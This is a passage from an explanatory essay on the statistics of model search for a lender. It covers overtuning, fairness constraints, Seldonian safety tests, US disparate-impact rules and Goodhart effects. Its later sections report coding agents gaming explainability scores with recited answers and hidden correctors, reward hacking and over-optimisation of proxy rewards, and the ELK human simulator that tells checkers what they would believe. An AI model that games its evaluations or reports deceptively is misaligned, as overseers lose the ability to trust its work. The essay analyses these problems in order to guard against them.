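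When an agent's conclusion is graded against a published explanation, that explanation may itself be doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points. The comparison also considers only the conclusion, so it gives no credit for careful experiments.

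The agent may also have memorized the answer. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude Opus 4.1, the language model behind the agent, could list the parts of the published circuit and their functions without any experiments. To test whether the agent relied on memorization, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent did use the results. Accuracy hardly fell at lower noise levels, either because the agent could still interpret the results or because it had memorized the paper.

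They propose a measure that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. On four of the five tasks they tried, groupings that did better on this measure tended to agree better with the experts. But the measure evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could group two heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do. A stricter test is to predict an unknown failure, as Gao and colleagues did for the bracket circuit, because an agent can't copy such a prediction from a published paper.

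## Requirements that can only be estimated from data

A search can count the leaves of a tree exactly, but some requirements depend on how a model behaves across a whole population, which the search can only estimate from a sample. Fidelity is one example, because nobody can compare an explanation with the model on every possible applicant. Other examples are fairness between groups and robustness, which can be measured as the share of decisions that stay the same when an applicant's reported income is slightly wrong.

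Estimates of these properties have sampling error, which means a different sample would have given a different number. More data reduces this error but doesn't help if the metric measures the wrong thing. Sampling error does the most harm when a search compares many candidates, because the search tends to pick those whose estimates are better than their true values by chance.

### Passing by luck

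Suppose the lender explains an opaque model with a short list of rules. It requires a fidelity of at least 0.90, so the rules and the model must reach the same decision for at least 90% of applicants. One candidate has a true fidelity of 0.88 and should fail. The search tests it on 200 applicants, so it passes if the rules and the model agree on at least 180 of them. If the applicants are independent, the probability of this is

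$$\Pr(X \geq 180) = \sum_{k=180}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.88^k\, 0.12^{200-k} \approx 0.227$$

If the search proposes 20 such candidates with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.773^{20}$, or 99.4%. On average, between four and five pass. The luckiest typically has a measured fidelity of about 0.92, so a lender that looks only at that candidate would think it met the requirement with some margin.

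The formula assumes that candidates are independent, but a real search tests them all on the same applicants, and similar candidates make similar mistakes, so there are fewer lucky passes than the formula predicts. However, a real search may also try hundreds of candidates and propose more like those that scored well, which makes lucky passes more likely. With 2,000 test applicants instead of 200, a single candidate would pass about 0.3% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent candidates would pass about 5% of the time.

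### Overtuning

Luck also misleads a search that looks only for accuracy. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measure how much it costs. They call the candidate with the lowest validation error so far the incumbent. A search has overtuned if its current incumbent does worse on new data than an earlier one did. If $\lambda_t^*$ is the incumbent after $t$ trials and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ is a candidate's error on new data, overtuning is

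$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \leq t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that any incumbent made on the first one:

$$\widetilde{\text{ot}}_t = \frac{\text{ot}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \leq t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}$$

For example, if the first incumbent has an error of 0.20, a later one 0.15 and the last one 0.16, the search has lost a fifth of its improvement. If the last one instead has an error of 0.21, relative overtuning is 1.2, and the lender would have done better to keep the first incumbent.

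Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test results. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement. In about 10% of runs, the search chose a configuration that generalised worse than the default or the first one it tried.

These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved on the first by at least 0.001, because the denominator would be close to zero. Some of those runs may also have ended worse than they began, so the 10% figure does not cover all searches. The results also varied between collections. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

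One collection of 14,400 random searches, each covering 500 configurations, allowed a closer look at the causes. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 lowered the odds of overtuning by 47%. Running five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single split, lowered them by 38%. The type of model mattered more, as the odds for CatBoost, a gradient boosting program, were five times those for an elastic net. In a separate comparison, Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search but by a smaller amount.

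Schneider and colleagues are less concerned about the gap between the winner's validation error and its error on new data, because a search for accuracy only has to rank the candidates correctly. This reasoning doesn't apply to constraints, because checking one means comparing an estimate with a fixed limit. An overly optimistic estimate can make a violation look like compliance even if the ranking is perfect.

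### Fairness limits during a search

Fairness is the requirement for which researchers have studied this problem most directly. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, describe several competing definitions. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates for both groups, whoever would repay. Equal opportunity, the standard in CAML's fairness test, requires this only among the people who would repay. Since exact equality is rarely achievable, they allow a gap of up to $\varepsilon$. For equal opportunity, this means

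$$\big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=1)\big| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model approves the applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, and $S$ is the group. Some of the definitions conflict with each other, and Perrone and colleagues want a person to choose between them.

FairBO, the method of Perrone and colleagues, applies constrained expected improvement with the fairness gap as the constraint. It changes only hyperparameters, so it works with any kind of model. Measuring the gap during the search requires each applicant's group, but using the finished model does not. Methods that set a different approval threshold for each group still require it at that stage, which Perrone and colleagues note could lead to legal challenges.

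Hyperparameters can make a large difference to fairness. When Perrone and colleagues trained random forests with random settings to predict reoffending, they found that accepting an accuracy of 0.67 instead of 0.69 could reduce the fairness gap from 0.13 to 0.04. These figures come from a plot of many models, so some of the improvement may be luck. They also found that models with stronger regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, tended to be fairer.

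The lender's estimates are likely to be particularly noisy here, because the smaller group largely determines the sampling error. Suppose the validation data include 400 men and 100 women who would repay, and a candidate's true approval rates are 85% for such men and 75% for such women. The gap of 0.10 is twice a limit of 0.05, but by a normal approximation the candidate will still appear to comply about one time in seven. Adding more men hardly helps, since even with 10,000 of them it would appear to comply about one time in eight.

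Constraints can also fail on new data because the search tends to select models near the limit. If reducing the gap lowers accuracy, the most accurate candidate that appears to comply will usually have a gap just under the limit, and a small error in the estimate is enough to put its true gap above it. Several models in the AutoxgboostMC demonstration had this problem.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, try to train models that satisfy constraints on new data as well as on the training data. They treat training as a game between two players, in which one adjusts the model's parameters to fit the training data and the other enforces the constraints on a separate validation set. The first player then can't satisfy a constraint merely by memorising the training cases. The researchers report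 that constraints hold significantly better on new data as a result.

A later comparison was less favourable. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) tested the two-dataset method on a standard income dataset, with a limit on the difference in positive predictions between groups. The method met the limit only marginally more often than enforcing it on the training sample did, and its error rate varied more because it left less data for fitting the model. The paper's own method adjusts the constraints so that they hold with a probability the user chooses, and in this test it achieved the chosen probabilities, from 60% to 95%. This is more useful to the lender, who can decide how often a violation would be acceptable.

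### A final test on fresh data

The most reliable remedy is to check the constraint, and not only the accuracy, on a held-out test set. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, provide a general framework for this. They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$, which is positive when a model misbehaves, and a tolerance $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns when given the data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

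$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \leq 0\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

For the lender, $g$ could be 0.90 minus the true fidelity, with $\delta = 0.05$. The lender doesn't need to know the true fidelity of any model, because the algorithm's designer has to make sure the guarantee holds.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. **Candidate selection.** It splits the data in two and searches as freely as it likes on the first part, but settles on one candidate.
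2. **Safety test.** It uses the second part to calculate a cautious bound on $g$, one that is too optimistic with a probability of at most $\delta$.
3. **Decision.** It returns the candidate if the bound is acceptable. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

Hoeffding's inequality is one way to get the bound. For $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 with an observed average of $\hat{m}$, the true average $m$ satisfies

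$$m \geq \hat{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With 200 fresh applicants and $\delta = 0.05$, the subtracted margin is $\sqrt{2.996/400} \approx 0.087$. To certify a fidelity of 0.90, the lender therefore needs an observed value of about 0.987, which means agreement on at least 198 of the 200 applicants. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 600 applicants.

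Hoeffding's inequality is this strict because it holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. Agreement between the rules and the model is either yes or no, so the lender can use the binomial distribution instead. If a candidate's true fidelity is exactly 0.90, its rules and model agree on 188 or more of 200 applicants only 3.2% of the time, and on 187 or more 5.7% of the time. Agreement on 188 applicants, or 0.94, is therefore enough. The table shows how often a candidate would pass each test.

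| True fidelity | No margin (180 of 200) | Binomial test (188 of 200) | Hoeffding test (198 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 22.7% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 3.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 68% |

Both safety tests almost always reject the candidate with a fidelity of 0.88, but Hoeffding's also rejects nearly every candidate at 0.95, which the lender would have been glad to use. The binomial test is clearly better for fidelity. Even with that test, the search should aim for about 0.95 from the start if the lender wants a good chance of getting a model.

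Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which usually needs a smaller margin than Hoeffding's inequality but gives only an approximate guarantee. In one experiment, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. Two versions of their algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95% probability.

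Another experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to adjust the insulin doses a patient takes before meals. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. When it couldn't find a safe improvement, it kept the initial treatment. The lender also needs a fallback, such as its current scorecard or an officer's decision.

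The guarantee is about the procedure, so the chance that a particular approved model is bad can be much higher than $\delta$ if the search rarely finds good models. Suppose 1,000 lenders all use the binomial test. For 990 of them, the search produces a candidate with a fidelity just below 0.90, and for the other ten it produces one at 0.95. About 32 of the bad candidates and about eight of the good ones pass, so four out of five approved models violate the requirement. The guarantee still holds, because only about 3% of the lenders ended up with a violating model.

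Holding back data also makes the search worse. Schneider and colleagues report that when Lévesque (2018) used a separate set to choose the final configuration, models generalised less well because the search had less data. The lender's safety test only approves or rejects a single candidate, but it also leaves the search with less data.

### Using the fresh data more than once

After a failed test, the lender will be tempted to adjust the search and try again on the same 200 applicants, which would turn the fresh data into another validation set. If it tests 20 candidates that are all just below the limit, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes the binomial test is about 48%, compared with 3.2% for a single candidate.

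A lender that expects to need several attempts can divide $\delta$ by the number of tests it plans. For 20 tests, each test has a tolerance of 0.0025, and the binomial test requires agreement on 192 of the 200 applicants instead of 188. Hoeffding's margin grows to 0.122, so even agreement on all 200 could not certify a fidelity of 0.90.

This correction works if the lender learns only whether each candidate passed and stops at the first pass. The lender could then have written down in advance which candidate to try after each failure. If it also sees the score, or which applicants the rules got wrong, it can fit the rules to the applicants in the test set, and dividing $\delta$ by 20 is no longer enough. A lender that receives new applications every week can avoid the problem by collecting a new test set for each attempt.

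### When the applicants change

All these bounds assume that future applicants come from the same population as the test data. Suppose the rules have a fidelity of 0.95 for salaried applicants and 0.80 for self-employed ones. If a fifth of applicants are self-employed, the overall fidelity is 0.92, which meets the requirement. If the share rises to two fifths, the overall fidelity falls to 0.89, even though the model and the rules are the same. A larger test set from the old population would only have made the estimate of 0.92 more precise.

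The lender could require 0.90 in each group. This would protect it against changes in the mix of groups, but not against changes within a group, such as a recession that leaves salaried applicants with unusual combinations of income and debt. To detect changes within a group, the lender has to keep testing on recent applicants.

Fairness is also hard to estimate, because equal opportunity depends on who would repay, and the lender only has repayment data for applicants whom the old model approved. A new model may therefore treat two groups equally in the test data but unequally among the applicants whom the old model rejected.

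### Less discriminatory models in US lending

Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without good justification. Even a justified policy can be unlawful if another policy would serve the same purpose with less harm to that group. For a credit model, this less discriminatory alternative might be a model that predicts default about as well but has a smaller gap in approval rates. An obvious way to look for one is to run a search that has a fairness constraint or returns a Pareto front of accuracy and fairness.

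Whether a lender must consider such alternatives now depends on the type of loan and the state. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since 1977 those rules had indicated that the act covers disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, states that it does not. The CFPB argues that the act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race and sex but doesn't mention the effects of a policy. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many objectors considered disparate impact especially important for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove.

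One of the CFPB's concerns was that liability for disparate impact would lead lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when they develop their policies. A constrained search like FairBO does consider them in one sense, since it compares every candidate model's results by group, although the finished model does not take an applicant's group as an input.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but courts may still overturn it. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reported on 12 November that the CFPB had asked the judge to uphold the rule. *Trump Administration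 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which two organisations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

Even if the challengers win, lenders may not be liable for what they did in the meantime. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* points out that the act protects anyone who follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. How courts would interpret "good faith" here is less certain.

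Other federal enforcement has also weakened. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission announced in August that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims. The housing department has proposed to rescind its own disparate impact rule, but people can still bring such claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court allowed them in 2015.

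Several states are moving the other way. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, 14 state attorneys general say that disparate impact protections remain enforceable. Illinois has gone furthest towards making lenders search for alternatives. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* explains that, from 1 January 2027, an Illinois lender whose model is challenged must show that no less discriminatory alternative would serve its legitimate purpose. Under the federal housing rule, the challenger must show that one exists. The Illinois law also doesn't expressly require the alternative to be reasonable or cost-effective.

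A search that finds no alternative can't prove that none exists, because it is limited to its search space and to the time and data available. A lender in Illinois would therefore benefit from recording what it searched and why it rejected each promising candidate, since a challenger may run a broader search.

Sampling error can mislead both the lender and someone challenging its model. The earlier validation data had 400 men and 100 women who would repay. If 20 alternative models are tested on that data, all with the same true gap of 0.10 as the lender's model and with independent errors, there is a 95% chance that at least one appears to have a gap of 0.05 or less. A challenger could present that model as proof that the lender had a fairer option, or the lender could adopt it and believe it had fixed the problem. Comparing it with the existing model on applicants whose data was not used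 in either search would probably show that it was no fairer.

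## How a search can pass the test and miss the purpose

Even with plenty of data, a lender could know to three decimal places how well a model scores and still hand its loan officers something they don't understand. The following argument suggests that searching for a model makes this more likely:

1. A search can't measure understanding directly for every candidate, so a measure has to stand in for it.
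2. People have checked that measure only on familiar kinds of model.
3. The search favours candidates with high scores, which takes it to unfamiliar kinds.
4. Some unfamiliar candidates score well in a cheaper way than by being understandable.

If all this is true, passing a test is weaker evidence that people can understand a model when a search has selected that model. Suppose 55 of a search's 1,000 candidates pass an explainability test. Officers would understand 50 of them, and the other five pass only because their printed descriptions leave out part of the model. If the lender picked one of the 55 at random, officers would have a 91% chance of understanding it. But the search returns the most accurate of the 55. If the hidden parts raise accuracy, as they seem to have done in Agentic-imodels, the lender will probably get one of the five that officers wouldn't understand.

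### Objections to the premises

Some searches involve human readers. Lage, Ross and colleagues, for example, used reading times to guide theirs. But reading time is also a stand-in for explainability, and even officers' answers to applicants' questions would cover only a few cases under test conditions. Some gap between the measure and the requirement therefore remains, though the lender can spend more to narrow it.

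The lender can also check the measure on the models the search selects, using new readers, instead of trusting results from older models. This is probably the best objection to the whole argument. But once the measure is corrected, the next search will optimise for the corrected version and favour models with whatever flaws it still misses.

A search can't reach unfamiliar models if its search space contains none, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to a lender that searches only decision trees of depth four. Agentic-imodels, by contrast, used a prompt ending in "BE CREATIVE!" to get its coding agent to build new kinds of model.

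Most searches reward accuracy as well as explainability, which gives a model that only looks simple an advantage over one that is. When explainability is all that counts, being understandable may be the easiest way to score well, because a short model is easy to build and describe. Singh and colleagues examined ten of their best models closely and found that eight combined a standard predictor with a display that the agent had optimised separately. Not all of these displays mislead, but a display optimised separately from the predictor can.

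A search can pass its test and miss its purpose even when no part is hidden. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses software that writes short labels for the dictionary items of a sparse autoencoder and keeps the label that best helps a language model predict where an item is active. A broad label, such as a grammatical category, can do well on this test for many different items without identifying any of them. The paper calls it a collision when one explanation describes several items, and it reports a collision rate of 82.1% for labels that experts wrote by hand. The paper predicts that automated labels will be at least as bad but has not yet tested this.

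The argument is therefore strongest when a search covers a wide space, rewards accuracy as well as explainability, and uses a measure that nobody has rechecked on the models it selects.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure that the law covers.

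A regressional effect arises because selecting for a high score also selects for error in that score. In the simplest model, the score equals the goal plus random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. Overtuning is one example, in which a search settles on a model whose validation score overstates how well it performs on new data.

In an extremal effect, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. This can happen because people inferred the relationship from too little data or because the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was designed for. The hidden correctors in Agentic-imodels fit this description reasonably well. Singh and colleagues note that no older model in their comparison had combined very accurate predictions with a high explainability score. The search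 produced models with this combination, including several whose printed equations leave out the part that makes them accurate.

A causal effect occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, in a way that breaks the measure's link with the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades changes the measure without changing what the students have learned. The closest case in explainability may be SoLU, an activation function meant to produce more neurons with an apparent meaning. In an ordinary network, such neurons may be a sign that the network keeps its concepts apart, but using SoLU to produce more of them may have made other concepts harder to see.

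An adversarial effect requires another agent whose goals differ from those of the people who set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, some coding agents in Agentic-imodels raised their scores with recited answers, although the prompt told them not to. People can also manipulate explanations, and training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable.

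These kinds of failure often occur together, and some cases are hard to classify. Leakage in concept bottlenecks could count as causal, because training changes the information a concept value carries, or as extremal, because the relationship fails in networks unlike the ones people had checked. The distinctions still matter in practice, because more test data reduces the sampling error behind a regressional effect but does not fix a description that omits half the model.

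### How much understanding a high score brings

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Let a candidate's score be $S = U + E$, where $U$ is how well officers would understand the candidate and $E$ is the measurement error. Suppose $U$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.6$.

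How much of that is understanding? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for this case:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[U] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[E]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

On average, understanding and error contribute to the selected candidate's score in proportion to their variances. The variances are equal here, so the candidate's expected understanding is half its score, or about 2.3. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of candidates.

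| Candidates | Best score | Expected understanding | With a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Understanding still rises, but by half as much as the score. A lender that took the score of 4.6 at face value would overestimate how well its officers would understand the model, but they would still understand it much better than they would a typical candidate. A larger search would help them further. If all errors were like this, the lender should discount the winner's score and keep searching.

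If the error has three times the variance of understanding, the best of 1,000 models scores 6.5, but its expected understanding is only 1.6. Selecting with a less accurate measure therefore gives a higher top score but a worse model.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The calculation depends on very large errors being extremely rare, but they are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is then typically about 38 and the second largest about 24, while understanding almost always lies between −3 and 3. The candidate with the largest error therefore nearly always wins, whether or not anyone could understand it. The winner's expected understanding is about 0.08, almost the same as for a randomly picked model. With a million candidates it falls to about 0.003, so in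 this case searching more candidates makes the result worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the goal's expected value falls back to its average as the required score rises. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit.

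El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation disappears, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong when it turns negative, which makes it harmful. With normal errors, the correlation disappears extremely slowly. It can turn negative when the error follows a power law, like the $1/x^2$ above, with a thicker tail than the goal. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

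$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal over all candidates. A correlation of 0.99 sounds excellent, but by this rule it would justify selecting only the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A search that returns one model in a thousand is far more selective than that.

Explainability scores probably do not have heavy tails. Many, such as the share of tests passed, have an upper limit, which Kwa and colleagues point out prevents the catastrophic case. They also examined two reward models, which score the outputs of language models, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails.

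### When the error depends on the model

The more realistic danger is that the explainability score has larger errors for some kinds of model than for others. Kwa and colleagues' favourable results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which they say seems to be false in practice, and it is probably false for explainability too. A four-leaf tree's score can't be very wrong, because a reader sees everything the tree does, but the score of a model with a hidden part can be wrong by a lot.

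Suppose that half of the lender's 1,000 candidates are readable, with an understanding of 1, and the measure's errors for them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are opaque, with an understanding of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. In a test that compares one random model of each kind, the measure ranks the readable one higher 83% of the time, which looks like good validation. But the highest score averages about 2.5 among the 500 readable models and about 5.1 among the 500 opaque ones, so the search will almost certainly return an opaque model.

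The search finds more extreme scores where the errors vary more. The errors here are normal and average zero for both kinds, so this happens without a heavy tail or a systematic bias. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the error's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. Stronger selection can then push the expected goal down without limit, even though the average error is zero at every level of the goal.

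An upper limit on the score doesn't solve this problem. If the best readable models and the best opaque ones all pass every test, they get the same score, and a search that also rewards accuracy will tend to pick whichever is more accurate.

### Experiments with proxy rewards

The best experimental evidence on over-optimisation comes from training language models with human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then optimise the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, just as a formula for reading time is a proxy for what officers understand.

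Measuring the true goal with people would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play their part. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised against the small ones and checked the results with the large one. The simplest method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-$n$, it is

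$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model and its training data. The true score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, returning to its starting point at $d = \alpha/\beta$. They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers before testing it with up to 60,000.

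Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy score can't explain a fall in the true score, because with only that kind of error the true score would rise whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, longer answers may be better within the ordinary range of lengths, so the reward model learns to prefer length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

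They also estimated the effect of collecting fresh human judgements during the process, which corresponds to a lender retesting its measure on each round of winners. For reinforcement learning, where the true score follows a similar curve, $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final true score under some simplifying assumptions. Retesting helps by reducing the extremal effect, but it leaves the regressional effect unchanged, so the winner's score still isn't trustworthy.

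The amount of human data also matters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what such data can support. If the true quality of the options is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain over the starting point is at most

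$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of options relevant to a given task. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

If the same limit applied to a lender with 500 comparisons from its officers, and $p = 1$, the bound would stop rising at about 2,700 randomly drawn candidates. Doubling the bound would take about 500 billion comparisons. A real model search differs from this theory in many ways, but it still seems that a long search needs far more human evidence than a short one.

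Optimising an imperfect measure of a goal often leads to worse results on the goal itself, but not always. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised imperfect rewards in many small artificial environments, and the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The figure depends on which environments and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't predict how often a search for explainable models would fail.

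They explain the fall geometrically, as a simplified version shows. Suppose a coding agent has one unit of effort to divide between simplifying a model ($a$) and tidying its printed description ($b$). Officers' understanding is $2a + b$, but the score is $a + 2b$. At first, the steepest way to raise the score is to increase both, with twice as much effort on $b$. The effort runs out at $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$, where understanding is 1.33 and the score is 1.67. After that, the score can rise only if effort moves from the model to its description. When all of it has moved, the score is 2 and understanding has fallen to 1.

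Stopping at the limit would have been better for the officers. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids such a fall. They also cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from reward hacking. The proof does not establish how often a reasonable measure fails.

### Answers that the checker would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which, unlike in the earlier cases, people can't recognise a bad result however closely they look.

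In one thought experiment, a computer system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor's internal values would have to reflect the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly.

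Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to read those internal values and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, so the search for a reporter has to rely on those. At least two kinds of reporter would fit them perfectly:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal values into human terms. If they imply that the diamond has gone, it answers "no".
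- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video. If the video would fool a person, it answers "yes".

The reporter is supposed to give the information in the predictor, but it is scored on how well its answers agree with people's. The direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score, though only the direct translator meets the requirement. If people make a mistake in the training data, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

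A lender could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose it trains a program to explain an opaque credit model, and officers mark each explanation as right or wrong. A program that learned what officers expect would cite missed payments whenever there were any, whether or not the model had used them. Unlike the vault's owner, the lender can check for this by removing the missed payments from an application and seeing whether the model's output changes.

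### Why complexity and running time don't settle it

Penalising complexity favours the direct translator only when it is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason, so its complexity depends on people. The translator needs only the connections between human concepts and the predictor's internal values, so its complexity depends on the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to describe. With a small predictor, the translator might take 10,000, and the penalty would select it. With a much larger predictor that represents the world in an unfamiliar way, the translator might take ten million, and the penalty would select the simulator.

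Penalising running time is more promising. The simulator has to reason through its model of a person to answer any question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage might last as predictors grow. But the translator may have to look up a huge number of internal values, and the simulator can be fast if the training questions require only easy reasoning. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether suitably difficult questions would give the translator a reliable advantage.

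"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers several other penalties and describes a possible way around each. One could penalise a reporter that works equally well with many different predictors, since a human simulator needs only the plan and the video. But a simulator could first check that it is connected to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if it isn't. Another penalty could target answers that are inconsistent across similar cases, but a more elaborate simulator could give consistent false answers.

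A later proposal was to detect a human simulator by testing whether the reporter helps predict people's answers on other tasks, as a simulator should. The Alignment Research Center, which devised the thought experiment, replies in *ELK prize results* that a disguised simulator could do badly on those tasks and still be simpler and faster than the translator.

These counterexamples show only that each penalty could fail. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a penalty if they could conceive of a single failure. They find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator in practice, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The simulator's complexity may also increase, because the people it simulates may get help from AI tools that improve along with the predictor. The thought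 experiment shows that a search can find the wrong reporter even if that reporter correctly answers every question people can check, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

### How much the replies help

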